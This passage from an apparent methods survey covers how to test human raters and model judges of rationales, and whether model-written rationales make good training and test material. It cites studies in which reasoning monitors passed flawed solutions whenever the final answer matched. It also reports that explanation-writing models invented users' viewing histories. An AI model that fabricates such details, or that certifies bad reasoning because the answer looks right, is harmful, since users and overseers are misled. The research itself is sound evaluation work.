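The planted faults should test the criterion being rated. Catching a rationale full of spelling mistakes would only show that raters are paying attention. To test necessity, it is better to plant a rationale that is true and specific but irrelevant to the verdict, such as the remark that fewer people drive when the schools are closed. If raters keep calling it necessary, either the instructions need rewriting or the raters aren't following them. If the instructions were the problem, agreement should rise after a rewrite.

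Twenty repeated pairs are enough for a rough check of one rater's consistency. Someone who picks a side at random will repeat ten answers on average, and 15 or more only 2% of the time. A rater who repeats 15 answers is therefore probably judging by something stable, though it could be style.

Pairs planted for quality control need a trial run. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) included 12 items as quality checks because earlier annotators had all agreed on them, but the new annotators disagreed. Annotators chose a single label in 83% of responses, so most of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individuals being unsure.

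Such differences can be large even with identical instructions, as Pastor and Oostdijk found when their annotators looked for unstated premises. Agreement was higher when the researchers counted only whether something was missing, not whether it was a premise or a conclusion. Studies of rationales could similarly merge "left only" and "right only" into "one of them". If agreement rises, the raters agree on whether the two rationales differ but not on which is better.

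Asking raters for their reasons can separate mistakes from real disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels and later judged their own and each other's explanations. Many apparent disagreements disappeared because annotators rejected labels they had first given. When raters judge rationales, their reasons could also show that one applied the strict necessity test while another judged necessity within one line of argument.

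Careless raters are a particular danger in an equivalence test because random answers pull the win rate towards 50%. If careful raters would prefer the human rationales in 68% of pairs, but the actual raters guess on half of them, the observed rate will be about 59%, which is inside a 10-point margin. With enough comparisons, researchers would then report a match that doesn't exist. They should therefore decide before the study how many planted faults a rater must catch. Nine out of ten is a reasonable minimum, since a rater who guesses between two rationales would catch that many or more only about 1% of the time.

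## Can a language model do the judging?

Comparing human and model rationales can take several hundred judgments for each criterion, and few researchers can pay qualified raters for that many. Many therefore use a model judge, a language model that rates the texts in place of people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected almost nine million ratings from 14 model judges and about 10,000 from 216 people. Researchers also use model judges to select rationales for training other models.

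In a fair comparison, both rationales defend the same correct answer, so a judge can't tell which is better by checking the answer. For example, "Traffic fell by a third that month, which weakens the mayor's claim" and "With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras" both support choosing A. The judge has to notice that only the second explains why the drop in traffic weakens the claim.

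### Flawed reasoning with a correct answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in sound solutions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. They removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

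All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at grading the damaged solutions. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning, every model caught at least 97.4%.

The researchers also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws in damaged solutions. Comparing these results with the models' favors the people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on those.

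Deleted steps are the most relevant flaw here, because a rationale that omits its warrant is also missing a step. All the models did poorly on solutions with deleted steps, and people were close to chance. Readers who can supply a missing step themselves may not notice the gap.

In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution derives the answer, 20 trucks, from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it doesn't contain. The case is not entirely clear-cut, because the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is a valid check.

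To test whether the correct answer was influencing the judges, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly passed and added one to each final answer. Between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, but the reasoning was just as flawed before the change.

### Errors in physics solutions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made on their own. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the correct answer despite a false step. Eight models, acting as monitors, then read each solution and reported whether it contained an error.

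The monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, was 63.7% without the correct answer and 79.6% with it. But giving them the answer helped them find errors only when the solution's answer was wrong, and they flagged 30 percentage points more of those solutions. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%, which could be due to chance.

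Most of the errors in those 24 solutions were harmless, such as a slip that the model later corrected. Only two affected the argument for the answer. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model answered "down" and gave as its reason that the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's reason. Two cases are too few to show how well monitors recognize unnecessary reasons.

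A second experiment gives stronger evidence that monitors rely on the answer they are given. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one.

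The monitors relied too much on a false answer that was described as correct, though some reliance is reasonable. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. When given the false answer, the monitors passed 55% of those solutions.

A model judge that is given the gold answer may accept any rationale that agrees with it, which complicates the advice to show raters the gold answer. Gold answers are also sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a wrong or physically defective reference answer in 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. Researchers should therefore run a model judge both with and without the gold answer, and check the rationales whose verdicts change.

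### False rationales that a verifier accepted

In Zhang and Wu's question-answering study, the DeepSeek verifier accepted some rationales that the researchers had corrupted with false facts. A human annotator who couldn't see the verifier's verdicts judged 50 of the study's cases.

| Rationale and verifier's verdict | Cases | Annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, rejected | 20 | 19 |
| Corrupted, accepted | 10 | 1 |
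| Original, accepted | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless paraphrase, mostly accepted | 10 | 8 |

The annotator and the verifier agreed on 74% of the rationales, but the annotator rejected or marked as unclear nine of the ten corrupted rationales that the verifier had accepted. The researchers had deliberately picked cases like these, so nine in ten is not the verifier's usual error rate. In another check, the verifier accepted 16 of the 42 rationales (38%) that a human had confirmed were corrupted.

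Asking the verifier about the answer and the rationale separately helped it catch corrupted rationales. Of the 131 that had passed under a single verdict, the verifier marked 109 as unfaithful to the source documents. The change takes little extra work, but it also directs the verifier's attention to the rationale.

Using a reasoning model as the verifier did not solve the problem. With DeepSeek-R1, corrupting the rationale changed the verdict in only 2% to 8% of cases. Zhang and Wu suggest that the model may have worked out for itself whether the documents supported the answer and discounted the rationale. That could be useful for checking answers, but a model that judges rationales has to take them into account.

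### Model and human ratings of explanations

Agreement can also vary by criterion. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025), Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write hints for students working on logic proofs and explain each hint. Two experts and a model grader scored more than 200 of the explanations on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Criterion | Experts' average | Model's average | Correlation between experts | Correlation between experts and model |
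|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the rules and the student's proof | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Justification (why take this step?) | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Subgoaling (how does the step help later?) | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The model grader scored justification slightly higher than the experts did. The low correlation is a bigger concern, because it means they often disagreed about which explanations gave a good reason. On subgoaling, the grader's scores were much too high and almost unrelated to the experts'. Subgoaling is about how a step helps with the rest of the proof, which is similar to how a fact supports a verdict. The experts agreed closely with each other on all four criteria, so vague definitions don't explain the grader's failure.

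Other studies are more encouraging. Wardatzky and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which model judges' ratings of explanations correlated highly with those of human annotators, at a fraction of the cost. In Wardatzky and colleagues' own study, people and models rated five kinds of explanation for film recommendations on qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. The five kinds differed in what the model writing them had been told. For four of them, the average human and model ratings were within 0.1 points of each other on a five-point scale. For the fifth, the gap was 0.5 points, but both groups ranked it last.

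Agreement on individual explanations was weaker. The model closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446. Agreement among people was still far lower, with an alpha that never exceeded 0.111. The comparison with models probably used people's average ratings, which even out individual tastes.

A model judge may therefore be a good guide to what people like on average without being a good judge of reasons. The kind of explanation participants liked most came from a model that had no information about the user's viewing history or how the recommendation was made. These explanations often included an invented history or favorite genre. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect such inventions, so a judge could match human ratings closely and still miss them.

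### How high agreement can hide the failures that matter

The physics study shows how a judge can do well overall without reading any reasoning. A program that only compared each final answer with the correct one would pass all 130 sound solutions and flag 83 of the 107 flawed ones (78%). Its balanced accuracy would be 89%, about nine points above the monitors' average when they had the answer. But it would miss the other 24 flawed solutions, which reached the correct answer despite a false step.

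The same can happen with rationales. For example, qualified raters and a model judge might assess 50 human and 50 model rationales for necessity and disagree only about fluent rationales that the verdict doesn't depend on.

| Kind of rationale | By people | By the model | Raters | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 30 | 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Obviously bad | 20 | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| Fluent but unnecessary | 0 | 10 | Fail | Pass |

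The judge agrees with the raters on 90 of the 100 rationales, and the correlation between their verdicts is 0.80. But the raters pass 30 rationales from each source, while the judge passes 30 by people and 40 by the model, which gives the model a 20-point lead in pass rate. The obviously bad rationales raise the correlation because they are easy to judge. The judge's errors all involve one type of rationale and all favor the model, so adding more rationales of the same kinds would not cancel them out.

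### Preferences for longer texts and a model's own texts

In the film study, people and models both rated longer explanations higher, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Content may explain some of this, because the lowest-rated kind of explanation was also the shortest, at about 28 words on average. But both groups also rated texts higher when they were harder to read.

People also prefer longer rationales, so comparing a judge's choices with their overall preferences may not reveal a bias toward length. A better test uses pairs in which the shorter rationale gives the reason and the longer one gives only extra detail. For example, the judge should prefer "Fewer cars mean fewer accidents" to a longer sentence about how unusual it is for traffic to fall by a third in a month.

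A preference for its own writing is a more serious problem when a model compares its rationales with human ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites earlier studies in which model judges systematically favored their own texts. Wardatzky and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favor answers from their own model family. Hiding the labels may not remove this bias, since a model may still recognize model-written text.

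A model that judges its own text may also overlook the gaps it overlooked when writing. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions correctly but give deliberately flawed reasons. Each model then judged its own text in a new prompt. The models recognized wrong reasons as wrong about 79% of the time, but incomplete reasons as incomplete only about 46% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

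The second figure may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers' example of an incomplete reason comes from a question about which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. The reason is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. A number that isn't divisible by 2 or 3 isn't always prime, but the reason rules out the other three options, so it is enough to answer the question. If the models wrote similar reasons, some of their supposed mistakes were defensible.

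Using a judge from another company helps, but the two models may still miss the same errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite studies that found highly correlated mistakes across leading models. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a qualified person.

### Testing a judge before using it

Researchers can test a model judge on part of the material before they trust it with the rest:

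1. Qualified people judge a random sample of the pairs that the model will judge, and answer the same questions. If the model agrees with them on 90% of 200 pairs, the 95% interval for the true rate is 85% to 93%.
2. The researchers calculate agreement separately for necessity and specificity, and compare it with agreement between two qualified people. They also report it separately for reasons to choose and reasons to reject an option.
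3. The model judges each pair twice, with the rationales in opposite orders. Wardatzky and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favor options that come later in a list. If the verdict changes with the order, it counts as a tie, and the researchers report how often this happens.
4. The judge comes from a different model family than the writer. A second judge from the writer's own family rates the same pairs, and any extra preference for the model's rationales is a rough measure of family bias.
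5. The researchers add planted rationales that are fluent but unnecessary or unspecific, and check whether the judge catches them.

The planted rationales should be as polished as the real ones and defend the correct verdict. The remark about school closures can serve as an unnecessary rationale. An example of an unspecific one is "However strongly people feel about it, this fact does not show whether the cameras prevented accidents", because it could be a reason for rejecting B, C or D.

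A model can write many such texts from a prompt like Mancoridis and Hitzig's, which asks for a correct answer that omits a key step and doesn't hint at the gap. People need to check every one, because six of the 48 corrupted rationales in Zhang and Wu's audit were not valid corruptions. A reason meant to be incomplete can easily be good enough, as in the example about prime numbers.

The test must also include sound rationales, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted fault. In the physics study, a DeepSeek model used as a monitor caught 97% of the flawed solutions without seeing the answer, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions.

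Fifty planted rationales for each fault give a usable estimate. If the judge catches 45 of the 50 unnecessary ones, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 79% to 96%. The researchers should set the pass mark beforehand, preferably based on the share that qualified people catch. If the judge passes for specificity but fails for necessity, it can still rate specificity, with people rating necessity.

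## Are model-written rationales good training material?

Human-written rationales are expensive, so researchers often train one model on rationales written by another. The table shows several ways to do this, using option A of the speed-camera question and the rationale that accidents would have fallen anyway with a third fewer cars.

| Use of the rationale | What the model receives | What it learns to produce |
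|---|---|---|
| None (answer-only training) | Question and options | "A" |
| Text before the answer | Question and options | The rationale, then "A" |
| Text after the answer | Question and options | "A", then the rationale |
| Extra input | Question, options and rationale | "A" |
| Example for a verifier | Question, rationale and "A" | The probability that this solution is correct |

A verifier is a model that scores several solutions to a question so that researchers can keep the best one.

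### Rationales as extra input

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave crowdsourced rationales to T5-base, a small Google model, to help it answer CommonsenseQA questions. To control for label leakage, they first sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by whether they leaked the answer and whether they added background knowledge. Only 59 added knowledge without leaking the answer. For one of these, the question is what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, the answer is "full of air", and the rationale is that air can't stay in an object with a hole.

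They then trained T5 with rationales for 5% of the training questions. The table compares this model with one trained on answers alone. Both models received a rationale with every test question.

| Kind of CoS-E rationale | Number | Answer-only training | Rationales for 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.7% | 59.9% |
| Adds knowledge and leaks | 82 | 46.3% | 87.4% |
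| Leaks, adds no knowledge | 547 | 46.8% | 89.0% |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0% | 54.7% |

The paper's headline gain of 47% is the relative increase in the first row, or about 11 more correct answers out of 59. Part of the gain comes from the model getting used to the format. The answer-only model had never seen a rationale, and adding rationales to its input lowered its overall accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%. Even rationales that neither leaked the answer nor added knowledge produced a gain of almost nine points, though rationales that gave the answer away helped T5 most.

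ECQA's rationales are better written, but they always discuss the correct option first, and T5 learned to exploit this. After training with 5% of the rationales, it scored 93.9%, but only 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences in the test rationales. When they also shuffled the sentences in the training rationales, it scored 86.4%, compared with 55.0% for the answer-only model. Shuffling doesn't stop the rationales from leaking the answer, however. In a separate test, people shown only the rationale could pick the right answer for 78% of ECQA questions.

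The strictest control was QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions with general statements that cannot leak the answer. Here, providing statements for 5% of the training questions was not enough. T5 scored 67.9%, below the 70.9% it scored after training on answers alone. When every training question had a statement, it scored 81.5%.

T5 also did worse when tested without rationales if it had trained with them. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 57.0% to 53.8% after training with 5% of the CoS-E rationales, and to 38.1% after training with all of ECQA's. The rationales therefore helped when T5 had them at test time, but training with them did not teach it to answer new questions without them.

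Sun and colleagues also trained T5 to write rationales, without giving it the correct answers. Crowdworkers compared T5's rationales with the human-written ones for 120 questions and found background knowledge in about 63% of ECQA's rationales and 42% of T5's imitations of them. For CoS-E, the figures were 46% and 38%.

The generated rationales were also weaker training material. A model trained with 5% of the ECQA imitations scored 79.3% when given human rationales at test time, seven points lower than a model trained with human rationales. When given generated rationales instead, it scored 44.6%, below the 57.0% that T5 scored from the question alone. T5 often got the answer wrong, so many of its rationales probably supported the wrong option.

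### Learning to write the rationale

By 2025, researchers could get rationales from much stronger models and usually trained a smaller model to write them. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 datasets and built 20,000 training examples for each. They trained LLaMA 2 7B either on the answers alone or to write a rationale before each answer. Writing rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped with science exam questions. But it lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, including a nine-point drop in judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

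The researchers also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They had each model answer every question ten times and used the most common answer's share as its confidence. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 points. Training with rationales reduced the error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvements, the error averaged 51 points after answer-only training and 6 points after training with rationales.

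Gains in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model's confidence is always near 100%, any gain in accuracy reduces its calibration error by about the same amount.

Rationales helped most on datasets where answer-only training worked badly. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to this trend. The formula in the paper has a plus sign where the trend requires a minus, and the corrected version is:

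gain in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy after answer-only training

The gain is zero when accuracy is already about 84%, and above that rationales tend to lower it. Part of this trend is inevitable, since a model that is already right 95% of the time can't gain 40 points.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced each rationale with a meaningless sequence of the same length. The drop disappeared, so they concluded that the rationales' content had caused it. They also examined 100 questions that the answer-only model got right and the rationale model got wrong. The rationale model's reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and merely repeated the problem in 23.

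Some of these errors are debatable. In one, the model classified a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business because it concerned a company's decisions, but the gold answer is science and technology. A model trained only on answers may learn the dataset's labelling habits, while a sensible rationale can lead to an answer that doesn't match them.

Another possible cause is that long rationales leave the answer with little influence on training. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token (a word or part of one), usually averaged over all tokens. If a rationale has 60 tokens and the answer has one, the answer accounts for less than 2% of the tokens averaged. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* by calculating the answer's loss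 and the rationale's loss separately, then adding them. They trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes on Chinese tasks such as reading comprehension and identifying a writer's stance.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rationale before the answer | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rationale after the answer | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
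| Separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

At every model size, placing the rationale before or after the answer was worse than leaving it out. With separate losses for the rationale and the answer, including the rationale helped, though only very slightly for the larger models. The balance between the two in the loss could also explain the result with meaningless sequences. A model soon learns to predict such a sequence, which then adds almost nothing to the loss, so most of the loss comes from the answer.

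Training with separate losses also helped on kinds of task the models had not trained on. The smallest model gained 14 points over answer-only training on a set of linguistic tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points on the four kinds of task tested.

### Human rationales against distilled ones

Those two studies show when model-written rationales help, but they include no human-written ones for comparison. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) compared the two directly on the financial task of deciding whether two numbers in a company's documents refer to the same fact. They first trained Qwen3-8B to write rationales, then used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 further questions, rewarding the model for correct answers.

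Eight annotators wrote the human rationales, and two financial experts checked them. The distilled rationales are the reasoning that a much larger Qwen model wrote before answering. For another set, the same large model was told to follow four steps: find each number, work out what it stands for, match names and dates, and decide. The prompt for this set contained two human-written examples but not the answer. The table gives the results on annual reports.

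| Rationales used in the first stage | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 91.8% | 82.3 |
| 10,000 human | 92.3% | 83.2 |
| 1,000 distilled | 90.4% | 79.4 |
| 1,000 by the large model, following the four steps | 92.2% | 83.6 |

Training on ten times as many human rationales raised F1 by less than one point. Training on distilled rationales gave an F1 about three points lower than training on the same number of human ones, but the large model closed this gap when it was given the steps to follow. The order was the same on a second task, sorting bank transactions by purpose, with scores of 87.2 for human rationales, 85.6 for distilled ones and 87.9 for those written with set steps. The differences between human rationales and those written with set steps are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

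Pang and colleagues conclude that the pattern of reasoning matters more than the number or quality of the rationales. As evidence, they had GPT-4.1 introduce errors into a quarter of the 1,000 human rationales while keeping the same steps. F1, averaged over annual reports and share prospectuses, was 77.7 with the errors and 77.2 without.

This conclusion depends on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Before that stage, training on 10,000 human rationales produced an F1 of 59.4 on annual reports and training on 1,000 produced 49.1, while the errors lowered the score by about two points. Reinforcement learning on a large supply of questions with known answers then closed most of the gap. The conclusion also applies only to tasks that people solve with the same procedure every time, which the researchers distinguish from varied mathematics problems.

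Law school questions seem to fall in between. A writer can always start on a "weaken" question by looking for the argument's unstated assumption, but the assumption differs from question to question. A rationale can therefore follow the pattern and still name the wrong assumption.

Another comparison used rationales as examples in a prompt, with no training. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) had Claude models judge whether one skill is essential for another, such as verbal communication for mentoring. Model-written rationales usually worked better than human ones, by up to 0.17 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers generated six model rationales for each example and selected those that worked best on a separate set of questions. They describe no such selection for the human rationales, which annotators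 had written while settling disagreements.

### What the gold-answer filter lets through

Researchers usually filter generated rationales by keeping only those that lead to the gold answer. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to ten tries at each question to reach it. The filter is easy to apply and removes many bad arguments, but a model can reach the gold answer by luck. On a question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Retries are most common on questions the model often gets wrong, so the rationales kept for those questions are the most likely to be bad.

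All of these rationales for the speed-camera question would pass the filter:

- Road safety is a serious matter for any town, so the answer is A.
- Fewer people drive when the schools are closed, so the answer is A.
- What counts against the mayor's claim is another possible cause of the fall in accidents, so the answer is A.

None of these rationales is both necessary and specific, but the filter accepts them because it checks only the final letter. A rationale could therefore give wrong reasons for rejecting B, C and D and still pass.

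Telling the model the gold answer makes the filter even weaker, since nearly every rationale will then end with the right letter. But Shi and colleagues found that people rated rationales higher when the model had known the answer. Pang and colleagues withheld the answer to prevent rationales that skip the reasoning.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how many bad rationales pass the filter. Llama 2 7B answered 59% of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly, but GPT-4 judged only 19% of the rationales for those correct answers to be valid. GPT-4 had the relevant facts for each question, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on 100 rationales.

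The 19% figure is so low partly because the model was weak and the questions had only two possible answers. If it had known the answer to 18% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would also have scored 59%, and more than two-thirds of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses. A current model on a four-option exam would produce far fewer lucky answers.

### Selecting rationales by pairwise comparison

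Bad rationales matter particularly for verifiers. Researchers normally train a verifier to give high scores to any solution with the right answer, which teaches it to accept bad reasons too. Kawabata and Sugawara developed a method that selects better examples without human help:

1. Llama 2 7B writes many solutions to a question, and the researchers keep eight with the right answer.
2. The same model compares two of the rationales and picks the more factual and logical one. It votes five times, with the order alternating, and the majority decides.
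3. The winners meet in further rounds until one rationale remains, after seven pairings and 35 votes.
4. The winning solution becomes an example of a good solution for the verifier. Solutions with wrong answers serve as bad examples.

To test the verifiers, the researchers gave each verifier five solutions to each question. One had the right answer and a valid rationale, two had the right answer and a flawed rationale, and two had the wrong answer. A verifier that picked at random would choose the valid rationale 20% of the time. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the verifier chose among five ordinary solutions.

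| Dataset | Valid rationale chosen, usual training | Valid rationale chosen, pairwise selection | Right answer, usual training | Right answer, pairwise selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| StrategyQA | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |

Pairwise selection made the verifiers better at recognizing valid rationales but barely improved the final answers, so measuring answers alone would have missed most of the benefit. Even the best verifier still chose a flawed solution almost half the time.

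The researchers also compared rationales chosen by the two verifiers, using 100 pairs per dataset, and preferred those from pairwise selection 60% to 63% of the time. Having the model score each rationale separately from 1 to 5 worked about as well as pairwise selection on DROP but worse on the other datasets.

When the researchers selected more heavily, by increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 64 or the votes per pairing from 3 to 20, the winning rationales became longer and the verifiers less accurate. Llama 2 apparently slightly favored longer texts, and this bias compounded with every comparison.

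The method selects rationales for factual accuracy and logic. The logic criterion overlaps with necessity because Kawabata and Sugawara count reasoning that is irrelevant to a valid explanation as a logical error, so the comparisons may remove some unnecessary rationales. The comparisons don't check whether a rationale would fit another option equally well. Researchers could ask the model to compare necessity or specificity instead, but as with any model judge, they would first have to test whether it detects planted faults.

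### Flawed rationales that still help

Newer evidence confirms that models can improve after training on flawed rationales. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. The researchers used millions of human choices to work out which property, such as being metallic, best explained each choice. Qwen2.5-72B then turned that property into a rationale, and the researchers trained image-reading models on 80,000 of these rationales and choices.

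Kimi K3, a stronger model, rated 93% of a sample of the rationales as using the intended property, but only 73% as factually correct and 70% as logically valid. It rated only 55% as linking the property to the objects in a natural way that set the odd one apart. This criterion is similar to specificity.

Even so, the trained models agreed with people more often. Qwen3-VL-4B matched the human choice 56.8% of the time after training, compared with 53.4% when the untrained model reasoned step by step. The largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, improved by less than a percentage point. The highest possible score is about 69% because the human choices are inconsistent.

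These comparisons can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the 80,000 human choices that came with them. A model trained on the choices alone might have improved as much.

Comparing the original rationales with a rewritten set is more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote all the rationales, and Kimi K3 rated more of the new ones factually correct (81%) and natural (62%), with almost no change in logic. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the new set scored 56.5%, about the same as with the original set. More accurate and somewhat more specific rationales therefore brought no measurable gain on this task.

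### Does training value depend on necessity and specificity?

How much a rationale helps a model learn to answer correctly seems to depend only loosely on its necessity or specificity. T5 gained most from rationales that leaked the answer, and Qwen3-8B did as well when a quarter of its rationales were wrong. Rationale quality appears to matter more for learning to tell good reasons from bad ones, since Kawabata and Sugawara's verifiers got better at this when they trained on better rationales. But none of these studies scored training rationales for necessity and specificity, so the evidence is indirect.

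An experiment could vary necessity and specificity directly. For each of about 1,000 exam questions, writers would produce four rationales for choosing the gold answer: one both necessary and specific, one only necessary, one only specific, and one neither. All four would be true, free of leakage and about the same length. Raters would use the alignment and negation tests to confirm that each rationale is the intended kind.

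Researchers would then train copies of one model on the same questions and gold answers, changing only the rationales:

| Copy of the model | Rationales in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Necessary and specific |
| 2 | Necessary only |
| 3 | Specific only |
| 4 | Neither |
| 5 | None (answers only) |
| 6 | Meaningless text of the same length |

Each copy would answer new questions without any rationale in its input. Researchers would measure its accuracy and check whether the rationales it writes pass the same two tests. They would also train verifiers on the four kinds of rationale and count how often each verifier prefers a necessary and specific rationale to a polished but faulty one. A second set of rationales, for rejecting wrong options, would show whether the results hold for elimination.

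Small effects would be easy to miss. With 943 test questions, the number in RULE, and an accuracy of around 70%, a comparison of two copies has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points. Comparing the copies question by question would detect somewhat smaller differences. Each condition also needs several training runs, because results vary from run to run.

The same design can test whether it matters who writes the rationales. Two models would train on unfiltered rationales for the same questions, one on human-written rationales and the other on model-written ones. A second pair would do the same using only rationales that pass both tests. If human rationales are better training material before the filter but not after it, necessity and specificity probably account for the difference. If the advantage remains, it must come from something else, such as the pattern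 of reasoning or the style.

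## Are model-written rationales good test material?

Test makers can use a rationale as a reference for scoring other rationales, as an answer option in a new question, or as the output they grade. A weak reference or answer option distorts every score that depends on it, whereas the test is meant to detect weak output.

### References written by GPT-4

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, built MMedBench, a set of 53,566 medical exam questions in six languages. They gave GPT-4 each question, its options and the correct answer, and asked it to explain in 100 words why that answer was chosen. For about 1,200 of the test questions, annotators then checked that the rationale agreed with the correct answer and explained the logic instead of just repeating the answer. They passed 94.7%, which left 1,136 reference rationales. Nobody checked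 the 45,048 rationales in the training set. If those would fail the same check at the same rate, about 2,400 are below standard.

The first check is easy to pass because GPT-4 knew the answer. The second excludes the worst label leakage, but neither check tests whether the rationale would fit another option or whether the answer depends on the rationale. For example, "What counts against the mayor's claim is another possible cause of the fall in accidents" would probably pass both checks, although it isn't specific to option A.

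Qiu and colleagues scored other models' rationales by their similarity to these references. One of their measures, BLEU-1, is based on the share of a rationale's words that also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is "With a third fewer cars on the road, accidents would have fallen even without the cameras." Changing "fallen" to "risen" makes the reason wrong but leaves 15 of the 16 words in place. "Lighter traffic alone can explain the drop in crashes" gives the right reason but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

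Models can also score higher on similarity by writing like GPT-4. ChatDoctor, a small medical model, scored 42.2 on BLEU-1 after training on MMedBench's answers and rationales. GPT-3.5, which wasn't trained on them, scored 26.0 but answered more of the questions correctly, 51.5% compared with ChatDoctor's 39.5%.

Five medical postgraduates also ranked rationales by six models, and they too ranked GPT-3.5 low, with an average score of 2.37, where 6 is best. But they could see GPT-4's reference as they ranked, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that they marked GPT-3.5 down for being brief. GPT-4 ranked the same models' rationales, and its rankings agreed best with the postgraduates', with a correlation of 0.660 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as exact words, was the best of the measures of similarity to the references, at 0.538.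 Some of that agreement may reflect the models' answers rather than their rationales, because the postgraduates also considered whether each model had chosen the correct option.

### Errors in human-written references

Human-written references can be flawed. Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers use to test leading models, has 2,500 very hard questions, not all of them multiple-choice. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts audit the questions, answers and rationales with help from models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

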